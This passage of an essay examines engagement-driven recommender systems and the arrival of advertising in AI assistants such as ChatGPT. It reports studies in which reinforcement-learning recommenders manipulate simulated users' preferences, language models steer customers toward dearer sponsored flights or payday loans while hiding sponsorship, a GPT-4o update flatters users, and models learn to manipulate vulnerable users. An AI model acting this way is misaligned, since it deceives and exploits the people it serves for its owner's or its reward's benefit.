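Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a different problem, in which the target leaves out something people value. In their worked example, the designer of a recommender cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the target. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so in the model the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more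 than 100. As one amount grows, each further increase requires giving up more of the others.

The table uses invented starting values and assumes that no amount can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Target | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
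| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first, because revenue and engagement quality start low. It then does harm, and total value falls by nearly 2 as the target rises by its last 0.14.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a similar result holds whichever valued items the target leaves out. If the system settles at the best possible score, everything omitted has fallen to its lowest possible level. If that level is low enough, the total value can end up below any given figure, whatever the optimisation algorithm.

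The proof in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) depends on several assumptions. The items must compete for limited resources, so that the system can always gain a little on its target by sacrificing something else. Pushing any item far enough must eventually become impossible or not worthwhile. The system must also keep optimising the same target until no improvement is left. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, recorded a concern in its summary of the reviews about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

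That concern is fair. The theorem implies that value will eventually fall, but it can't show whether Facebook has reached that point. If a feed is still near the start of the table, better optimisation would help its users.

Experiments have not settled the matter either. Most compare only two feeds, one ranked and one chronological, so they can't show whether the gap widens as ranking improves. Epstein and colleagues compared X's ranking with its users' values, not a cruder version of the ranking with a more accurate one. Their study therefore didn't test the claim in Stanford HAI's article on X that the better the algorithm reads people's behaviour, the further it drifts from what they care about.

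A platform could test the third premise directly by randomly assigning users to different strengths of engagement ranking and asking users in each group which posts they wanted to see. Until one does, the premise has good theoretical support, including Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective selves, but little direct evidence.

### What causes the harm

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) challenges the fourth premise. It reviews behavioural research and concludes that people are mistaken to think that algorithms are largely responsible for exposure to problematic content, or that social media is a primary cause of broader problems such as polarisation. The Facebook experiment around the 2020 election supports the paper on misinformation, since the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy posts than the ranked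 one. But ranked feeds on Twitter and Bluesky contained more outrage than chronological ones.

The premise also separates causes that work together. Narayanan argues in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that many of social media's problems come from human behaviour and algorithms together. He gives the example of American politicians who became less civil after learning that uncivil posts got more attention. Chronological feeds then show those posts too, so the supply of content can look like an independent cause even when ranking is partly responsible for it.

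An algorithm can show people what others click on, which weakens the objection that people simply get what they click on themselves. William Brady and his colleagues, who ran the Bluesky experiment, found that about 16% of posts on the site contained in-group, moral or emotional content and 6% were toxic. According to Kellogg Insight, only a small, active minority of people in the study engaged with either kind. An algorithm that treats their reactions as a sign of popularity can push the same posts to everyone else.

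It is easier to test the fourth premise by asking what would change if the ranking changed but the users, posts and owner stayed the same. People would see a different amount of outrage. Their feelings about the other party might change by a couple of degrees on a 100-point scale, as in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. No experiment on ranking has found a lasting change in well-being. The premise is well supported for what people see, weakly supported for how they feel about the other party, and unproven for their well-being.

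### Whether recommenders make users more predictable

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the best way for software to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find what people like. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes the passage and asks for evidence. Russell suggests that people with more extreme political views click more predictably, so making people more extreme would help the software maximise clicks. Computing's *Social media* reports that he claimed in his BBC Reith Lectures that such algorithms already control what people take in more successfully than any dictator in history.

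This can happen only if what people see affects what they click on later, and the training method credits the software for those later clicks. A model trained only to predict whether someone will click the next post gets no credit for next month's clicks. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward over time, gives that credit, and YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders that use it. A long A/B test could have a similar effect, because it favours the version with the most clicks over the whole period, including clicks from people whose tastes that version changed.

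Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated the process. Their software makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that showing this user right-wing articles makes them more likely to click left-wing ones, up to a 75% chance.

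Suppose each right-wing article raises the user's chance of clicking a left-wing article by 5 percentage points, an invented figure. Seven of them raise that chance from 40% to 75%. The software gets about 0.7 clicks from those seven articles and 17 from the remaining 23, about 18 in total. It would have got 12 by recommending only left-wing articles.

The software learned a strategy much like this. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer the user's politics. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles to left-wing users for the second quarter, and left-wing articles for the rest. It did the reverse for right-wing users and recommended mostly centrist articles to the centrist.

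However, this complicated strategy earned rewards similar to those of a crude rule that recommended the first ten articles at random, then stayed with whichever source had done best. The result also depends on the assumption that seeing the other side's articles makes people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on earlier research but simplified it heavily. They acknowledge that the simulation, which trained on five invented users, provides little evidence of how tampering would appear on a real platform.

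Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used a different model in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, in which each user's taste is a point on a circle. Users at some points choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving users to those points. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with a far-sighted one trained by reinforcement learning. They then used three sets of preferences to judge the items users had chosen.

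| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Far-sighted, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| The user's at the start | 2.0 | −0.1 | 6.2 |
| Those the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.0 | −1.1 | 4.6 |

The far-sighted recommender had the highest engagement, but its choices were worthless when judged by the preferences people started with. The short-sighted one also shifted people's tastes, though less. The recommender in the last column was penalised for choices that would have suited people poorly without its influence. The penalty largely solved the problem but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might not accept.

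Carroll and colleagues used only simulated users and designed the simulation so that manipulating them would be rewarded. They wrote that the extent of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". CITRIS, a University of California research institute, nevertheless announced that the study had revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate people's preferences, beliefs and mood.

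Newer research has found parts of the mechanism on real platforms, but apparently not all of it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* is the best evidence that a deployed ranking can change opinions. On Russell's account, we would expect people to become more extreme, but Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation. They also did not test whether the new opinions made people's clicks easier to predict.

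*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a working platform. A temporary campaign intended to promote social good changed what people clicked on, the recommender learned from those clicks, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. This shows that a recommender can make a brief change in behaviour last. But people designed the campaign, and the software may have detected tastes users already had, whereas Russell's claim requires the software to create new tastes because they help it meet its objective.

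Ranking can also influence beliefs without any such strategy. In an experiment described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), around 1,000 people stated their beliefs before and after reading a feed, and different groups saw posts chosen by different rankings. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* explains that each feed contained only three posts, so the experiment can't show how long the effects would last or how they would build up.

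Some models suggest limits to the process. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), nearly all the recommenders led individuals to buy a wider range of things while making purchases less diverse overall. Such customers would become more alike without their individual tastes narrowing. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who notice their tastes drifting and ignore recommendations until their tastes return to what they were.

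Researchers could test Russell's claim with the method Google used to measure whether people learn to ignore advertisements. They would randomly assign people to a short-sighted or a far-sighted recommender for several months, then show everyone the same feed. If the people who had used the far-sighted one were then easier to predict, that would be the first direct evidence for the claim. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

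Even a positive result wouldn't prove harm, since people's tastes change anyway and a good teacher changes them deliberately. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift people's preferences, both in total and in any one step, from how they would have developed under some reference system. These limits depend heavily on the choice of reference system. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations, but on a real platform most people would find a random feed useless and leave.

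### Three diagnoses

The premises do not establish what kind of failure this is. The target may serve the company but not its users, which is a conflict of interest. It may serve neither, which means the company has chosen a bad proxy for its own goal. Or the system may change its users until they fit the target. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would happen if the company got a perfect measure of what its users want.

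| Diagnosis | Who loses | What the perfect measure would change |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | Users | Nothing, unless competition, law or conscience gives the company a reason to act |
| Failed proxy | Users and the company | The company would adopt a better target |
| Changed users | Users, by the standards they started with | It depends on whether the company measures their old preferences or their new ones |

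The complaint against Amazon alleges a plain conflict of interest, in which executives knowingly accepted irrelevant advertisements because the ads made money. If that is true, the executives did not mistake a proxy for what users wanted.

Ad blindness is the best example of a failed proxy, because Google showed fewer ads once it had measured the lost income. Brady thinks social media companies may be approaching a similar point. He told Kellogg Insight that their focus on short-term engagement has been very profitable but may soon bring diminishing returns, and cited early signs that people are using social media less than they did a year earlier.

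Kleinberg and colleagues also favour the failed-proxy explanation. They argue that platforms' incentives aren't the whole problem, because even a company that wants happy users can mistake use for happiness. That is a good reason not to blame everything on greed, but it doesn't explain why a company keeps optimising for use after it learns of the mistake.

Some cases fall between the two. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a system's target to a contract that can't cover every situation. Contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee everything, because some promises cost too much to enforce, and because one side may benefit from leaving something out. Similarly, a platform might not measure regret because doing so is difficult or because the answer would be inconvenient, and outsiders can't tell which.

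### People choose the targets

People choose the targets these systems optimise for and can change them, which talk of misaligned optimisation can obscure. YouTube replaced clicks with watch time, Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction, and X cut its published weight for a reply by more than half. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023) reports that some people at the platforms agree with critics who want a target closer to long-term value for users.

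The alternatives may also reduce engagement very little, since the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested hardly changed how long people stayed on average. If a company keeps a harmful target when a better one would reduce engagement so little, its executives have made a decision. Calling the result misalignment excuses them by implying that the software escaped their control.

The objection defeats any version of the argument in which nobody can correct the system. It also removes the omitted-values theorem's assumption that the target never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend changing the target regularly. At each step, people would choose as targets the things that matter most to them then, relative to the resources those things require. In the worked example, revenue and engagement quality were the right targets at first because they were low. Once all four amounts reached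 5, no trade between them was worthwhile, and the designer should have stopped the system.

This remedy works only if the system sacrifices nothing needlessly and people intervene before it has moved far. They must also notice that diversity and well-being are falling, although diversity is hard to measure and well-being is harder still. Most importantly, whoever changes the target has to care about diversity and well-being. An owner who values only revenue and engagement would prefer the later stages in the table to the earlier ones and would see no reason to intervene.

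Users have much less control than owners. Someone who dislikes X's weights can switch to its chronological feed or leave, but can't change the weights. The objection therefore shows who is responsible for the target, but not that the target serves users. It supports a conflict of interest over a failed proxy as the explanation wherever a company knew of the harm and had an alternative that would have involved little loss to itself. Facebook reportedly refused to extend its limits on reshared posts if that meant a material loss of engagement. This case meets the first condition but not the second, because Facebook expected the loss to be substantial.

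### Four cases

Advertising and engagement ranking usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which is responsible. Experiments on X and Bluesky cover both together, each alone, and neither.

| | Engagement ranking | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Company funded by advertising | X's ranked feed: more anger and more use | X's chronological feed: less anger and less use |
| Researchers with nothing to sell | Bluesky engagement feed: more outrage, no detectable rise in posting, liking or sharing | Bluesky chronological feed: less outrage |

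The difference between the columns remains in the bottom row, so an owner's wish to sell advertisements is evidently not necessary for the effect on outrage. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that Bluesky's openness "let us build the algorithms ourselves", which means no company's commercial interests or political aims could have influenced the ranking during the test.

The rows can't be compared in the same way to measure what advertising adds, because X and Bluesky have different users and the experiments took place in different years. The Facebook holdout group comes closer to a fair comparison, because its members used the same ranking without the advertisements. They valued the service about as much as everyone else did. But the company that designed their ranking was still funded by advertising.

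On Bluesky, the engagement feed looks like a failed proxy for what users want. It brought no detectable rise in activity, and after the election users enjoyed it less than the feed that limited the influence of extreme accounts. Anyone who had adopted it to please users would have wanted to replace it. On X, switching to the ranked feed increased engagement, which gives an owner who sells advertisements a reason to keep it. Whether this kind of ranking is a mistake or a conflict of interest can therefore differ between owners, and nobody could tell which it is from the code.

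Other Bluesky feeds show a different distortion, one that can arise without an advertising company. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) examined 250 independently run feeds and found 64,853 sets of posts with identical text. In a third of the sets, a feed included one copy and left out another. Authors whose posts a feed had never shown before scored 0.061 lower on a scale where the score is 1 divided by the post's rank. For a post in tenth place, that is a drop to about 26th. The loop resembles the one on large commercial platforms, where attention leads to more attention, though the audit covers who gets seen, not how angry the posts are.

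In the Bluesky test, Brady and his colleagues imitated a kind of ranking that companies had developed while selling advertisements. The advertising motive may therefore explain why such rankings exist, even though they work the same way without it. But there is reason to doubt that it is the whole explanation, because Netflix judged its service by viewing time for years before it sold advertisements.

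## Advertising and engagement in AI assistants

OpenAI ran ChatGPT for more than three years before selling advertising on it, and by then hundreds of millions of people were using it. The move into advertising is recent enough that readers can compare the company's promises with its practice almost month by month. Engagement needs separate treatment because ChatGPT had problems with it before it carried any advertising.

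### From last resort to a billion dollars

In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at Harvard, "I hate ads." He called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). According to Forbes India, he argued that advertisements risk misaligning a company's incentives with those of its users, and said he would rather people paid directly for a service that worked in their interest. In 1998, two years before Google began selling advertisements, its founders had given a similar warning.

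OpenAI, too, seems to have changed its mind about advertising for financial reasons. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements on adults in the United States who used ChatGPT's free version or its $8-a-month Go subscription. More expensive subscriptions would remain ad-free.

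In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. It also said that it put trust and user experience above revenue and did not optimise for time spent.

OpenAI's advertising test began on 9 February. By the end of August, advertising was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion from more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI added pay-per-click pricing in May, after three months, whereas Google took 16 months to move from charging advertisers each time an ad was shown to charging them per click. By August, most OpenAI campaigns used either pay-per-click pricing or bidding aimed at an outcome such as a sale.

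OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March, less than seven weeks into the test, that the advertisements had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but it gave no figures. The Pandora experiment showed that short tests can understate how much advertisements put people off, so OpenAI's early result is only mildly reassuring.

### Choosing an advertisement from a conversation

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to plan a week's walking in Scotland, mentions a sore heel and a tight budget, and several messages later asks what to wear on her feet. The conversation contains more about what she needs than a search for "waterproof hiking boots" would.

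Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords that suit their products. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, explains that the software compares the current conversation with these hints, the advertisement's text and the page it links to. If personalisation is on, it also uses signals from the person's wider use of ChatGPT. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's October account, reports that a purpose-built language model interprets what the person wants over several messages, runs the auction and places the advertisement.

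The auction is second-price and weighted by relevance, and OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click. OpenAI doesn't publish the formula, but if it multiplies the bid by a relevance score, much as Google multiplied it by the click-through rate, a $5 bid with a relevance of 0.6 would beat a $3 bid with a relevance of 0.9. In February, OpenAI had said that when several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. Either that description was simplified or the rule has since changed to favour higher bidders.

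How ChatGPT uses past conversations to choose ads varies by country. At the February launch, it used them by default, though people could turn this off, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has Ads for Free and Go Tier Users* (2026). *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a later arrangement in which people must opt in first. Until they do, ChatGPT uses the current topic and limited information such as their general location and device type.

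OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals, such as numbers of views and clicks, and never see the chats. Advertisers can also give OpenAI information, either by installing its Pixel, a piece of code that reports what visitors do on the advertiser's website, or by sending records of sales through a separate connection. This information is behavioural surplus even by the stricter of Zuboff's definitions, since ChatGPT doesn't need it to answer questions.

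OpenAI also offers "custom audiences", which on other platforms usually means lists of people an advertiser already knows. Yet Samantha Jacobson, who runs its advertising partnerships, told a conference that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less" than what the person is trying to do. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* points out that this view suits a company that has promised not to hand over detailed data about its users. Jacobson's view can still be consistent with offering custom audiences, since an advertiser may care mainly about the conversation and still pay more to reach a former customer.

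What advertisers can learn about a chatbot's users also depends on the ordinary tracking code in its web pages. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) examined 20 popular chatbots and found that 15 shared the web addresses or identifiers of conversations with outside advertising, analytics or social media services. An address can show that a particular browser opened a particular conversation, though it doesn't necessarily reveal what someone typed.

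### Who sees the advertisements

In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a Brookings Institution article, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost tiers. They had published an audit with Ro Encarnación in August, using 91 simulated accounts designed to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. The accounts received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

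Lower-income accounts were more likely to receive advertisements. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98, so at an income $50,000 higher, the odds would be a little over a third as high. If the poorer account saw advertisements in 10% of its conversations, the richer one would see them in about 4%.

The audit can't show what caused the difference. Advertisers' targeting may have caused it, or the simulated accounts' conversations may have covered different topics. Race had no statistically significant effect, though the sample was too small to rule out an effect. The difference is probably larger among real users, because people with more money can more easily afford an ad-free subscription.

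SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing tools, tested 50,006 commercial prompts and found advertisements on about a quarter of them. Roughly one in seven of the advertisements had effectively nothing to do with the prompt, according to Search Engine Land. In one case, an electricity company's advertisement appeared with a question about newspaper subscriptions. Poor matching annoys users without helping advertisers, so OpenAI has good reason to fix it.

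The number of places for advertisements in ChatGPT is growing. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a trial that shows several advertisers in one ad unit, and Engadget's *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* reports plans for visual advertisements that appear while people generate images.

### Google and Anthropic

Google has placed advertisements closer to its AI's answers than OpenAI has. Its AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes for the search results page. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compares companies' official positions, notes that advertisements can appear above, below and, in some countries, within these summaries. Google sells these advertisements through its existing search auctions. But it said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for advertisements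 in its Gemini chatbot (Goldman, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, 2026). Google can wait because it already earns money from people who search.

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising. It ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements users had not asked for. Its stated reasons were that people bring personal matters to these conversations, and that advertising would give a company a motive to prolong them.

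The promise was also good marketing for Anthropic, which sells subscriptions and business access and attacked OpenAI's advertising plans in a Super Bowl commercial. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that the ad-free policy will be temporary, because Altman changed his mind about ads and Anthropic could do the same. This prediction is speculative, but the policy is easier to keep while Anthropic earns its money from other sources.

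### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

OpenAI says it keeps advertising out of the instructions that produce ChatGPT's answers. Researchers have tested what might happen if a company included advertising in such instructions.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as a travel assistant whose owner earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour those airlines. When a customer asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored ticket and an unsponsored one that cost about half as much. Averaged over rich and poor customers, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored ticket more than half the time.

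In another test, the customer asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model mentioned a sponsored alternative and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship of an alternative it brought up |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
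| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

The model that promoted the expensive ticket least was also the worst at disclosure, so ranking the models by either column alone would be unfair. None of the models made false statements about prices or flight times, but some praised the sponsored flight more than the facts justified, which a check for false statements would miss.

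The models recommended the expensive ticket to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Changing the commission had a less consistent effect than changing the customer's wealth, which suggests that most models were responding to a hint rather than calculating the company's profit. Telling the models to serve only the customer usually helped, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

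*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and zero respectively.

A table listing the two prices side by side makes the worse deal hard to recommend, but it protects only people who think to ask for one, and it helps little when every option is bad. In another test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders. The OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000.

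These percentages depend on how researchers count. Maier and colleagues first measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%, because the model judging the answers had run out of space before giving its verdicts. Even so, both teams found that a mild instruction is enough to make many models act against the customer's interests. Neither team tested ChatGPT as OpenAI sells it, with advertisements below the answer, so the results show what keeping advertisements separate from answers prevents, not a failure that has already occurred.

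### Whether people notice

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that guessed people's interests from their messages and worked suitable products into its answers. They randomly assigned 179 participants to a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. Even with the label, 49% of participants did not notice any advertising.

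People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. They found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when it labelled the advertisements. A company that chose between these versions by user ratings would therefore leave its advertisements unlabelled, although participants called the practice manipulative once they learned of it.

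Purchases may also be a poor guide to how well an assistant serves its users. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants picked a book using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. Some chatbots had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books, and one had to do so without being noticed. Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Persuasion changed which books people chose, but they kept their books about as often with or without it. They may have been equally happy with the sponsored books, or they may never have found out what they would have picked for themselves.

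People discuss illnesses and religious doubts with chatbots, and a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans warned of "manipulating users in ways we don't have the tools to understand" (quoted in AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*). OpenAI keeps advertisements away from health, mental health and politics, but said at the launch that it would expand as its safeguards improved.

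### Engagement and approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then had. This was nine months before the company announced any advertising. Users soon posted examples of the updated model praising poor ideas and endorsing whatever they told it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, and for this update it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In early May it explained that these ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users in its A/B test had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

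The flattery looks like the result of a failed proxy, because no advertiser gained from it and OpenAI dropped the update once it saw the effect. The episode also shows that replacing engagement with ratings doesn't remove the problem. A thumbs-up expresses approval directly, so in some ways it is better evidence than a click, but people give it moments after reading an answer, before they have acted on the advice.

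Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Training the model on either their ratings or their return visits would have made it more flattering.

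Average ratings can also hide harm to a few people. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Real users may give fewer clues about themselves than simulated ones. But if 2% of a company's conversations were with vulnerable users, a random sample of 100 would include about two of them, and the company could easily overlook the pattern.

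OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent rules out the most obvious form of engagement ranking. However, OpenAI doesn't specify in the promise which measures it uses to decide whether a new model passes its A/B test, and those could still favour engagement indirectly.

Advertising adds a reason to prolong conversations. PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search* (2026) reports data from Similarweb, a web traffic measurement company, on how far into a conversation advertisements appeared. For some leading advertisers, the typical position moved from the seventh or eighth exchange to between the 14th and the 22nd within about three weeks. A conversation that answers the person's question in four exchanges would earn nothing from those advertisers, although showing an advertisement late may be considerate, since by then the person has compared the options.

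### Comparison with early search

| | Google, 2000 to 2003 | ChatGPT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals collected | Queries and clicks | Conversations, ratings, clicks on advertisements and sales that advertisers report |
| Who pays | Companies that license the search engine, and advertisers | Subscribers, businesses and advertisers |
| Place of the advertisement | Above or beside the results | Below the answer |
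| What an outsider can inspect | A ranked list of links | An answer that may differ each time |

ChatGPT has richer information for targeting advertisements than early Google had. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* argues that a chatbot can infer what a user intends to buy from a long exchange and, when a conversation has nothing to do with buying, use data from advertisers instead, as social media companies do. Similarweb found that 83% of the queries that triggered advertisements in ChatGPT would not have triggered a Google shopping advertisement, so OpenAI can sell advertising where search engines did not.

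Both companies attracted users, were warned about advertising by their own leaders, and then sold advertisements when they needed money. But OpenAI already had millions of paying subscribers when it started selling advertisements, so it has income that doesn't depend on advertisers. The audit by Friedler, Lurie and their colleagues also found the advertisements clearly separated from ChatGPT's answers, so advertising has not yet visibly changed what the answers recommend.

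Advertisers' influence would be harder to see in an AI assistant's answers than in search results. A shopper using a search engine can scroll past the advertisements to the links below. If an assistant names three pairs of boots, the shopper can't tell from the screen whether it left out a better pair.

Researchers could still use ad-free subscriptions to test whether advertising affects an assistant's answers. Suppose they ask for advice on boots thousands of times from both free accounts and paid ones without advertisements, and one bootmaker appears in 20% of the answers on each. After it starts advertising, its share rises to 26% on free accounts and 21% on paid ones. The one-point rise on paid accounts presumably comes from something else, such as new reviews, which leaves five points that advertising might explain. With 4,000 answers from each account type both before and after the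 advertising starts, a five-point gap would be nearly four times the typical difference due to chance.

The comparison would fail if OpenAI changed the free model just as an advertiser started, so researchers would need to repeat it with many advertisers who started on different dates. It would also miss any favouritism that affected paid accounts equally, which researchers could detect by comparing advertisers with similar companies that don't advertise.

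Outsiders could track engagement-seeking behaviour by giving every new model the same prompts. Some prompts would describe bad plans, to measure how often the model approves of them. Others would ask questions with short answers, to measure how often it adds an invitation to keep talking. If both rates rose after advertising began, and rose more on the free tier than on the paid one, the most likely explanation would be the financial incentive to keep users engaged.
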